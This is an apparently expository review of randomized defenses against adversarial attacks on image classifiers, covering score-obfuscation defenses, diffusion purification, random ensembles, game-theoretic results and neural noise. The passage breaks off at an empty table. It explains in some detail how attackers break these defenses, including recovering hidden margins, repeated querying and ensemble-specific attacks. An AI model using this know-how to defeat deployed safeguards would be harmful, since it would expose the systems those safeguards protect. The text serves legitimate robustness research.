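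Their own defense is meant to mislead searches in both directions. It divides the margin into intervals of length τ and reports one of two values within each. If the true margin is r above the bottom of its interval, the upper value is hτ + (1 − h)r above the bottom and rises with r, while the lower value is hτ − hr above the bottom and falls as r rises. Narrow alternating strips determine which value the attacker sees, so a small improvement can look like a large gain or a loss.

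Fu and colleagues also describe a random version that chooses between the two values by a coin toss. They use it in their proofs because independent tosses are easier to analyze, but they advise against deploying it. An attacker can send the same picture repeatedly until both values appear, then follow the higher one, which always rises and falls with the true margin. They say that seeing both values takes five queries on average with a fair coin, but it takes three, because each query after the first has an even chance of revealing the other value. The deterministic version always gives the same answer for the same picture, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

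In their tests, the deterministic and random versions performed almost identically. Under the most effective of four search tactics, one network kept 60.9% accuracy with the deterministic version and 61.3% with the random one, compared with 1.6% with no defense. None of the tactics repeated queries, so the comparison did not test the weakness that made them reject the random version.

Both versions also have a simpler flaw. An attacker who knows τ and h can solve for r from a single query. Measured from the bottom of the interval, upper values always lie above hτ and lower values below it, so the attacker can tell which kind the defense has reported. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, hτ is 1.8, and a true margin of 7 is reported as either 8.5 or 7.5. A reported 8.5 is 2.5 above the bottom of its interval, so it must be an upper value, and r = (2.5 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1. A reported 7.5 is 1.5 above the bottom,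 so it must be a lower value, and r = (1.8 − 1.5)/0.3 = 1. If the attacker knows the method, as is usually assumed, the defense would have to keep τ and h secret, and an attacker could probably estimate them by watching where the reported margin jumps.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue against randomness on the general ground that averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias. Their defense uses the network's gradients to choose slightly altered probabilities that keep the top label but give the attacker a misleading direction. This adds about 15% to the running time.

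With 1,000 queries per picture, the Square attack succeeded on 31% of CIFAR-10 pictures against this defense, compared with 47% against random scaling and 81% against input noise. The paper then tried both averaging and reversing direction on an ImageNet vision transformer. The more successful tactic for each defense had a success rate of 30% against gradient confusion and 36% against random scaling. These results may make both defenses look stronger than they are, because ten repetitions per step left only 100 steps, and random scaling was much less effective against attackers who used 25 repetitions.

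The explanation is also incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the misleading direction differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. An attacker who is 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the possible progress with each small step, so the wrong direction alone seems unlikely to account for such a large fall in success. Javeri and colleagues say that the measured angles do not establish the cause.

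Random scaling, the dashed-line defense and gradient confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged, so they don't hinder an attacker who uses only labels. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. This limits how much a defense can gain by distorting scores, because an attacker can switch to labels once using the scores takes too many queries.

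## When a noisy defense works, is the randomness the cause?

Most random defenses do more than behave unpredictably. Smoothing, for example, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and other defenses clean up the picture before classifying it. When such a defense resists an attack, the vote or the cleaning may be the reason. One way to check is to reset the random seed before every prediction, so that the defense works as before but uses the same noise each time.

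### Fixing the seed

Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three published defenses this way. They attacked the random and deterministic versions with PGD on CIFAR-10 images, using each defense's published code and the PGD variant its developers had used.

With about five or more noisy copies, the random and fixed versions of randomized smoothing were equally accurate under attack. Smoothing usually uses about a hundred copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining predictions at many points around the picture. A vote over many copies gives much the same result whichever copies the engineer uses. Fixing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage, even though the attacker could then aim at a known set of copies.

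In the energy-based defense, a network scores how closely a picture resembles the training data. The defense adds random noise to the picture, adjusts the picture in small steps to improve its score, and then classifies it. The random and fixed versions were almost equally robust, whether the defense processed one, two or five noisy copies of the picture.

The seed mattered more for DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. DiffPure also adds noise to the picture and then cleans it, but it uses a separate diffusion model for the cleaning. It classified 88% of the attacked pictures correctly with random noise and 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and cycling through three raised it to 88%. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, since accuracy was still 67% without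 any variation in the noise.

### Repeated attempts

Lucas and colleagues' other objection to fresh noise is that an attacker becomes more likely to succeed by submitting the same altered picture repeatedly. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label, not gradients or scores. If a classifier labels the picture correctly with probability p on each try, it gets all N tries right with probability p^N, so 99% accuracy on one try falls to about 37% over a hundred. With a fixed seed, there is still a 99% chance that the one noise pattern gives the right label, but if it does, the label stays right however often the attacker submits the picture.

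To measure the effect on smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. At every size, including the usual hundred copies, repeated submissions pushed the random version's accuracy below the fixed version's. Pictures with close votes are the most vulnerable. If 60% of a picture's noisy copies get the right label, a vote over 100 copies is wrong about 2% of the time, so a hundred submissions have almost a 90% chance of producing at least one error. At 80%, a hundred submissions would almost never produce one.

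Fixed noise is worse than fresh noise when an occasional error does little harm but a persistent one does. Suppose a car's camera takes thirty nearly identical pictures of an altered road sign. With fresh noise and p = 0.99, the classifier will probably misread one or two of them at most, so the car can go by the majority. With fixed noise, the classifier will misread about one altered sign in a hundred in every picture, and an attacker who finds such a sign can use it against every car with the same seed. Fixed noise is safer for a malware filter, where a single error is enough to let the malware through.

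This comparison is valid only if holding the noise fixed does not make the first attempt easier. That was roughly true for smoothing and the energy-based defense, but not for DiffPure.

### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure processes a picture in three steps.

1. It mixes the submitted picture x with random noise z, giving √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·z, where ᾱ falls from 1 toward 0 as the share of noise grows. With common settings for CIFAR-10, √ᾱ is about 0.95 and √(1 − ᾱ) about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise is then about five times as large as the largest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.
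2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, often about 100. In each step it estimates the noise in the picture and subtracts a little of it. The standard version also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise at each step.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

DiffPure therefore has two sources of randomness, the initial noise and the noise added during cleaning. It uses one draw of the noise and returns one answer, rather than taking a vote as smoothing does.

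In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from the originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect an attacker's changes instead of reversing them. These findings contradict the usual explanation, which is that the initial noise drowns out the attacker's change and the cleaning then restores the original picture.

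According to Liu and Wei, purification moves similar pictures closer together. They took slightly different versions of one picture, about 1.0 from their common center, and purified them all with the same noise. The results were 0.24 from their own center. When they purified one picture repeatedly with different noise, the results were 3.28 from their center. The noise determines which nearby picture comes out, and the attacker's change has little effect.

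The squeezing gives some protection that does not depend on randomness, because it shrinks the attacker's change before the picture reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei tested this with the noise fixed and known to the attacker. Purification over 20 steps shrank small random changes to 42% of their size, and accuracy under attack was 1.0%. With 50 steps, the figures were 30% and 8.6%. Longer purification also damages the picture more. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a moderate length gave the best accuracy under attack, because short purification made gradients easier for the attacker to compute and long purification caused too many errors on ordinary pictures.

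### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that randomness is the main source of DiffPure's robustness. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. DiffPure classified 89.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.0% when the attack used one random draw per step, and to 56.0% when it used EOT with ten draws.

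They then gave the attacker advance knowledge of the noise. For this test they used a smaller diffusion model, with these results:

| Noise the attacker knows in advance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise only | 45.4% |
| Noise added during cleaning only | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Most of the robustness disappeared only when the attacker knew all the noise. Another version adds no noise during cleaning, so an attacker who knows the initial noise can predict its behavior completely. That version lost almost all its robustness against such an attacker.

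Liu and Wei found much the same in separate experiments. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 71.9% with unpredictable noise, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws of the noise, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. The ImageNet attack computed its gradients as if purification left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that this shortcut works badly on diffusion models because they change even clean pictures considerably. The true ImageNet figures are therefore probably lower.

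### Comparing the two results

Lucas and colleagues attribute about three quarters of DiffPure's robustness to the cleaning itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DiffPure keeps only a little over a third of its robustness (16.8 of 47.3 points) when the attacker knows the noise. In Liu and Wei's experiments, it keeps two fifths. The undefended classifier gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so nearly all of this accuracy is due to the defense.

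One possible explanation is that Lucas and colleagues did not remove all the randomness. They call the initial noise DiffPure's only random component and say they reset the seed for it, but the standard cleaning process also adds noise. If that noise still varied, their fixed version was partly random, and the table above shows that a partly random version can keep much of its robustness.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Resetting a seed usually fixes everything the generator produces afterwards, so the cleaning noise may have been fixed too, and Lucas and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether it was. The sizes of the drops don't match either. Knowing only the initial noise lowered the defense's score by 2 points in Liu and colleagues' test, while fixing the noise lowered it by 21 points in Lucas and colleagues' test.

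There is better evidence that the original attack was weak. The random version of DiffPure kept 88% accuracy under that attack, close to the 89.3% that Liu and colleagues measured without an attack. DiffPure's developers had reported only 70.6% under an attack with a budget of 8/255. Lucas and colleagues don't state the original attack's budget or how many draws it averaged over.

Even that figure was too high. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced part of the problem to the gradients. Purification runs the diffusion model many times, and computing an exact gradient through all the runs can take too much memory, so DiffPure's developers used a numerical method that saves memory but can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim attacked a shortened version of purification, with fewer and larger steps, and computed its gradient directly. With 200 PGD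 steps and 20 draws per step, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%.

The choice of attack matters too. Lucas and colleagues used a form of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, AutoAttack still left DiffPure at 63.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points higher than PGD with averaging did. Liu and colleagues found a bug that explains some of this gap. AutoAttack counted an altered picture as a success after one wrong label, which can happen by chance when the defense is random. When they tested each altered picture 20 times instead, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, close to their own PGD result.

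A weak attack also explains why three noise patterns worked as well as unlimited ones. If the pattern changes with every query, the attack follows the gradient for a different pattern at each step. An attacker who knew that the defense cycled through three patterns could average the gradients over all of them. Lucas and colleagues' DiffPure result shows that a little variation was enough to disrupt one attack, but it is poor evidence of how much robustness the cleaning provides.

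### Is the random part real protection?

Liu and Wei describe the part of the robustness that depends on randomness as gradient masking, the problem Athalye and colleagues found in earlier defenses. Against most of those defenses, a single change to the picture worked for nearly every draw of the noise, but DiffPure makes such a change much harder to find. When Liu and Wei designed attacks for two different noise patterns, the changes had a correlation of only 0.08, and an attack designed for one pattern left accuracy at 77.4% on another. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack on a given pattern only to 0.17.

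Liu and colleagues tested whether a complete list of the possible noise patterns would help an attacker. They gave the attacker 128 patterns and averaged the attack over all of them. The resulting change increased the loss, but less than a change aimed at the one pattern in use.

An attacker who has one attempt and cannot predict the noise needs a change that works for as many draws as possible, and averaging over draws is a sensible way to look for one. Against that attacker, much of the gap between 47.3% and 16.8% is real protection. Part of the gap is due to stopping the attack too early, since accuracy fell from 47.3% to 41.0% when Liu and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws. The whole gap disappears if the attacker learns the seed.

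It is unclear how well the protection withstands repeated attempts, because that depends on more than the average accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 50% after one attempt. If half the pictures always survive and the other half never do, trying again gains nothing. If every picture instead has a 50% chance of surviving each attempt, ten attempts defeat 99.9% of them.

Attackers can also do better under a different limit. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, makes broad, smooth changes. It keeps the picture similar to the original by a measure of human perception, with no fixed limit on each pixel. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report that it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10. They explain that the changes resemble natural features of images, so the diffusion model does not remove them. This kind of attack can apparently make a change that works whatever the noise.

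### More noise or better cleaning

Two defenses from 2026 try to improve on DiffPure. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses much more noise than DiffPure, both at the start and during the cleaning. This would normally turn the picture into a different one, so NADD repeatedly pulls it back toward a random point near the submitted picture. It stops pulling before the end, because otherwise the process restores the attacker's change and accuracy under attack falls almost to zero.

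Wesego and Rooshenas's defense, TARO, adjusts the picture in steps. In each one, it cleans one copy with a little noise, which preserves detail, and another with more noise, which removes more of the attack. It then moves the picture toward a combination of the two cleaned copies.

The table compares the two with DiffPure and an adversarially trained deterministic network. All results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier.

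| Defense | PGD with averaging | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| NADD | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training, no noise | 66.0% | 63.4% |

A defense should be judged by its worst result, so the deterministic network, at 63.4%, is ahead of NADD, at 59.5%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report a record 44.2% for NADD under AutoAttack, against 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network they list. But AutoAttack overstated the robustness of random defenses on CIFAR-10, so NADD's lead on ImageNet may not be real. Their tests vary the amount of noise but not the attacker's knowledge of it, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain if the seed were fixed. They leave attacks designed specifically for NADD to future work.

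TARO's 88.3% comes from a weaker test, which used 20 steps of PGD and a shortcut for the gradient. The AutoAttack test computed gradients through the whole process, but on only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points. TARO's accuracy was only 69.2% against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the other purification methods in the same comparison resisted these attacks better than the ℓ∞ attacks. The 88.3% may therefore be too high because the ℓ∞ attack missed changes that would cause errors. TARO also averages each prediction over 20 noise draws, which makes it more like smoothing than like DiffPure.

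Wesego and Rooshenas show how misleading an incomplete gradient can be. CLIPure, another defense that adjusts the picture step by step, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under attack. The gradient used in that attack left out part of the calculation of how the adjustments respond to a change in the input. The programming library PyTorch omits this part by default. With the full calculation, accuracy fell to 0%.

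Liu and colleagues compared adding randomness with improving the cleaning directly. Extra noise during the cleaning raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 56.0% to 59.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.3% to 85.3%. Training the diffusion model to remove attackers' changes as well as random noise raised accuracy under attack to 62.1%, with no loss on ordinary pictures. The same training also made their smaller model more robust against an attacker who knew all the noise.

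## Can a random classifier, in theory, beat every deterministic one?

Experiments compare particular defenses under particular attacks, so they can't settle whether the best possible random classifier would beat the best possible deterministic one. Several theorems address this question. Some show that randomness helps and others that it is unnecessary, mostly because they make different assumptions about which classifiers the designer can choose from.

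### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who knows it, but one who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

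Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the same situation with classifiers. Suppose f₁ and f₂ both label a picture correctly. The attacker can fool either one with a change within the budget, but no single change fools both. If the designer always uses f₁, the attacker fools it every time. If the designer picks f₁ or f₂ at random for each prediction, the attacker must guess which one will run, and the system is right half the time. With ten classifiers, no two of which fail under the same change, the system would be right nine times in ten.

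### The case for mixing

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters: How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model two-class classification under attack as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses a change for every input. The attacker tries to maximize the adversarial risk, which is the expected share of errors under attack, or one minus the robust accuracy. In a pure equilibrium, neither side randomizes, and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

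Such an equilibrium can exist if the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. When the classes are two overlapping bell curves, for example, the attacker pushes every input as far as possible toward the other class, and the best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic because many of the changes are pointless, so they penalize it by λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered input. The attacker then alters only inputs it can move across the boundary. Afterwards, the strip on each side of the boundary contains inputs that belong on the other side, so the defender should swap the labels in the two strips. The attacker then changes its attack, the defender changes the classifier again, and so on. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium.

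They also prove that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier h₁ in this game. The mixture runs h₁ with probability α and otherwise runs h₂, the classifier with the swapped labels. Suppose λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8. Against h₁ alone, each input carried across the boundary is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the attacker. Against the mixture, the same change is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 because it fools h₁ but not h₂. The attacker could also fool h₂ alone by changing inputs that lie farther from the boundary, but the gain of 0.2 would be less than the penalty of 0.3.

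The proof depends heavily on that penalty. It requires α to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ, so as λ approaches zero, α approaches 1 and the mixture becomes h₁ alone. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who can alter every input without penalty, which is the kind of attacker standard robustness tests assume.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two neural networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second in the ordinary way on pictures altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network for 80% of predictions and the second for 20%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reported 0.55 accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was slightly lower, at 0.80 rather than 0.83.

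### A better attack on random ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the gain came from a weak attack. Pinot and colleagues had used PGD with EOT, averaging over the two networks with their exact probabilities. This attack can fail badly when a system chooses among a few very different classifiers.

Suppose the attacker can move an input a distance of 1. The boundary of f₁ is 0.9 to the east and the boundary of f₂ is 0.9 to the north, so moving east fools f₁ and moving north fools f₂. But the average loss rises fastest to the northeast, and a move of 1 that way goes only 0.71 east and 0.71 north, which fools neither. The system then looks perfectly robust under PGD, although the attacker could make it fail half the time. Restarting PGD from other points doesn't fix this, because the average loss is highest to the northeast.

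Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most often.

1. Find the shortest route to that classifier's boundary.
2. Add enough of a push in that direction to the current change to fool the classifier, and scale the result to fit the budget.
3. Keep the new change only if it doesn't raise the system's expected accuracy.

For two-class linear classifiers that all label an input correctly, ARC provably finds a change to the input that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear near the current input and repeats the procedure in small steps, but the guarantee no longer holds.

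They rebuilt the two-network mixture with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 61.1% under PGD but 40.7% under ARC, lower than the first network's 45.7% on its own. The mixture also did worse than a single adversarially trained network when they tried four other network designs and three other datasets. ARC was just as effective against three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Choosing among those three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD and 14.9% under ARC, so on average more than two of the three networks misclassified the same altered picture.

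Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this training method gives the second network no robustness of its own. If so, the original 0.55 is also impossible. The attacker can fool the first network on at least 58% of pictures, which leaves at most a 20% chance of a correct answer. On the other 42%, the attacker can fool the second network, which leaves at most an 80% chance. Overall accuracy is then at most 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 45%.

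### What a mixture gains

In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found an exact formula for the benefit of mixing:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching-penny gap.

The matching-penny gap at an input is the share of members that the attacker could fool by choosing a separate change for each, minus the largest share that any single change can fool. Shares are weighted by how often the system uses each member. The first share gives the average risk, and the second is the share that fails in the mixture, where the attacker has to commit to one change.

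The example has four points in a plane, and the attacker can move each by a distance of up to 1. The positive point counts for half of the data and each of the three negative points for a sixth. The classifiers are linear, so each divides the plane with a straight line. The positive point lies almost directly between the two negative points at the sides, so no line can protect all three from the attacker. A line also can't protect the positive point together with the bottom negative point and either side point. A linear classifier that protects the positive point can protect only one negative point, so its lowest possible risk is 1/3. One that doesn't protect the positive point has a risk of at least 1/2.

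The table shows the probability of an error under attack for two of the best lines and for an even mixture of them.

| Point | Class | Share of data | Line f₁ | Line f₂ | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Risk | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

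The whole gain comes from the bottom point, (0, −2). Both lines are vulnerable there, but to different changes, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Weighted by the point's share of the data, that gap is 1/12, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

Compared with the best single classifier, choosing one at random can reduce the risk by anything from 0 to 1. If the classifiers' boundaries are parallel, a change that fools the more robust of two vulnerable classifiers also fools the other, so the reduction is always 0. At the opposite extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues surround a single point with infinitely many lines, one in every direction, each just within the attacker's reach. Each line alone has a risk of 1, but a line chosen at random has a risk of 0 because any one change fools only one of them.

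### When random ensembles help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their risks, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. An even mixture has a risk of

½(η₁ + η₂ − P),

and it beats both classifiers only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. For example, with risks of 0.50 and 0.56 and P = 0.10, the even mixture has a risk of 0.48. If P were only 0.04, its risk would be 0.51, and the designer should use the first classifier alone. An uneven split never beats the better of these two options. Mixing a robust network with a very fragile one is therefore unpromising, and an experiment that finds a 90-to-10 split to be best has probably used a weak attack.

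They also show that no mixture of a larger ensemble can have a risk below the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the kth lowest risk among its networks. Five networks that each have a risk of 0.58 could in principle reach 0.116, or 88% robust accuracy. Real networks fall far short of this, because an input change that fools one usually fools others.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method, BARRE, adds networks one at a time and trains each on pictures altered to fool the current mixture, including the new network. Five 20-layer networks trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Much of the gain came from having several networks, since five trained independently reached 45.8%.

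The random ensemble's main advantage is that it runs only one network per prediction. With four networks, BARRE reached 46.4%, matching the 46.3% of a deterministic ensemble that ran all four and averaged their scores. The five-network mixture also beat a single larger network that reached 46.2% with almost four times as much computation. This is one of the few cases in which a random defense beats deterministic ones that use similar amounts of computation, under an attack designed for it. However, the mixture has to store all five networks. ARC also has no guarantee for neural networks, so a better attack might reduce the 47.4%.

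### A deterministic replacement for two classes

The same paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues contains a result in the opposite direction. For any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier has an equal or lower risk.

The proof turns the random classifier into a family of deterministic ones. The random classifier labels x positive with some probability h(x). Each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that labels x positive when h(x) is greater than α. The risk of the random classifier is at least the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all α. At least one of them has risk no higher than that average, so it is at least as good as the random classifier.

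In the four-point example, the even mixture labels a point positive with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are only two different threshold classifiers. If α is below 1/2, a point is positive when either line labels it positive. This rule fails on all three negative points, and its risk is 1/2. If α is 1/2 or more, a point is positive only when both lines label it positive. This rule protects both side points, because one of the lines always labels them negative. It also protects the bottom point, because the attacker would need a single change that makes both lines label it positive. Its risk is 0. The average of the two risks is 1/4, which is the risk of the mixture.

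The two results are consistent because they compare the mixture with different sets of classifiers. The mixture beats every straight line but loses to a rule that labels a wedge-shaped region positive, which no single line can do. If a designer's set of classifiers already includes every such combination of its members' regions, mixing the classifiers gains nothing.

The deterministic replacement for a random ensemble is a weighted vote of its members. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the replacement is a smoothed classifier, although the best threshold may not be one half. Both take more computation than a single random draw. So with two classes, randomness can save computation or make up for a limited choice of classifiers, but it can't achieve a lower risk than every deterministic classifier.

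### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one, however complex. Suppose three equally common inputs belong to different classes, and an attacker can move any two of them to a shared point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to assign each shared point to one class, so it can fully protect only one input, for a risk of 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two classes with equal probability at each shared point, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

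Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study which data allow a random classifier to beat every deterministic one. They draw a graph in which each input is a dot, and a line joins two inputs of different classes if the attacker can move both to the same point. A deterministic classifier can protect any set of inputs with no lines between them. A random classifier can protect each input with some probability, as long as the probabilities add up to no more than 1 for any group of inputs of different classes that the attacker can move to the same point.

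For example, suppose five equally common inputs form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, for a risk of 3/5, while a random classifier can protect each with probability 1/2, which lowers the risk to 1/2. Randomness would not help in a ring of four, because a deterministic classifier could protect two of the four inputs, also for a risk of 1/2. Odd rings cannot occur with only two classes, because the classes have to alternate around the ring.

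The random classifier's advantage can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. If every pair among K inputs of different classes can meet but no three can, the random classifier can have a risk of 1/2, while the best deterministic one has a risk of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the risks are 0.50 and 0.99. This arrangement is impossible under an ℓ∞ budget, because inputs that can all meet in pairs can then also meet at a single point. But odd rings are possible under that budget, and larger graphs based on them also bring the advantage arbitrarily close to 1/2.

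These proofs cover finite collections of inputs, and we can conclude little from them about photographs. If no two inputs of different classes can be perturbed to the same point within the budget, a deterministic classifier can achieve zero risk, so randomness can't lower it. The advantage of randomness is also hard to calculate in general. The 2025 paper proves that checking whether it reaches a given size for a given collection is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method for large collections is unlikely to exist.

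### The value of a secret draw

All of these gains assume the usual white-box attacker, who cannot predict the next draw. The matching-penny gap is the amount by which the mixture's risk rises if the attacker can see or predict the draw. In the four-point example, the risk rises from 1/4 to 1/3, the average of its members' risks.

The theorems also measure expected error on a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying would eventually make the mixture fail on all three negative points, giving it a risk of 1/2, worse than either line alone. The rule that requires both lines to agree would still have a risk of 0.

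### Fixing the draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for derandomizing classifiers. The designer fixes t sets of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier on every input once with each set, and takes the majority label as the answer. The attacker may know all t sets.

The proof has to rule out an altered input on which most of the fixed draws happen to be wrong.

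1. Choose a margin η between 0 and 1/2. Consider the inputs for which every allowed change leaves the random classifier's error probability below 1/2 − η.
2. For any one altered version of such an input, the chance that the majority of t draws is wrong shrinks exponentially as t grows.
3. If the attacker can choose among |A| altered versions, the chance that the vote fails on at least one is at most |A| times larger. The number of draws therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of |A|.

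The theorem uses t = (100/η²)·log(|A|/δ) draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is then at most δ plus the share of inputs that do not meet the condition in step 1.

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of draws required, but the number is still huge for pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 17³⁰⁷² altered versions within a budget of 8/255. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 87 million draws, and the classifier would have to run on all of them for every prediction. The formula's factor of 100 is larger than necessary, but even a standard tighter bound requires more than 400,000 draws.

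The vote can also have a higher risk than the random classifier. Suppose the random classifier is wrong slightly more than half the time on 20% of inputs and never wrong on the rest. Its risk is about 10%, but the vote is wrong on nearly all of that 20%. In general, a risk of ε can rise to 2ε/(1 − 2η) + δ, which is slightly more than double when η and δ are small. If the random classifier instead has a small error probability on many inputs, the vote removes almost all of the errors. The theorem is also consistent with the examples that have more than two classes, because the random classifiers there have an error probability of exactly 1/2 on every input, so no input meets the condition in step 1.

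Ahmadi and colleagues tried a smaller version of the idea on a defense that fills three quarters of a network's first-layer filters with random numbers. The original defense draws new filters for every prediction. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the fixed networks reached 63.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.5% for the original defense with a vote over 30 fresh draws. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%.

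Fixing the draws did no harm in these tests, but 11 separately trained networks may do better than one for reasons unrelated to randomness. The attacks may also have been too weak. AutoAttack includes strong versions of PGD, so it should have lowered a deterministic system's accuracy at least as much as 20 steps of ordinary PGD did, but accuracy was four points higher under AutoAttack.

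## What does noise do for nervous systems, and does copying it help artificial ones?

Neurons rarely respond the same way twice to the same stimulus. Animals nevertheless recognize things in conditions that confuse artificial networks, and some researchers suspect that the noise helps. It may just as well be a problem that brains have to overcome. The evidence is better for some proposed uses of neural noise than for others, and engineers who have copied it have had only modest success.

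### Where neural noise comes from

A neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage across its outer membrane and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the voltage reaches a threshold. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, in their 2008 review *Noise in the Nervous System*, describe noise at every stage from the senses to the muscles, much of it from ion channels and synapses.

Ion channels are proteins that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane. Heat makes them open and close at random, according to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*. At junctions called synapses, one neuron releases packets of a chemical signal to another. The release involves so few molecules that their random behavior does not average out, according to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. Synapses probably contribute more noise than ion channels, which *A consensus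 layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks second.

A neuron may respond differently because the animal's attention has shifted or because of input from brain areas that nobody is recording, so some of the variation between responses is not noise. *Neural Code* describes a continuing debate over how much of the variation is unmeasured signal. Neurons in a dish respond very reliably when an experimenter injects current directly into the cell body, which suggests that they are not inherently erratic, although this method bypasses the synapses.

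### Stochastic resonance

Stochastic resonance occurs when a moderate amount of noise makes a system respond better to a signal than no noise would. Physicists introduced the term in 1980 in a theory about the timing of the ice ages. *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) counted more than 2,300 publications that had used the term, about a fifth of which concerned neurons.

Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1. The input is 0.5 with a signal and 0 without one, so without noise the neuron never fires and its output carries no information about the signal. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, it fires with probability 1 − Φ((1 − s)/σ), where s is the input and Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. A spike is more informative about whether the signal is present when the firing probabilities with and without the signal differ more.

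| Noise σ | Fires without signal | Fires with signal | Difference | Difference if the threshold is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
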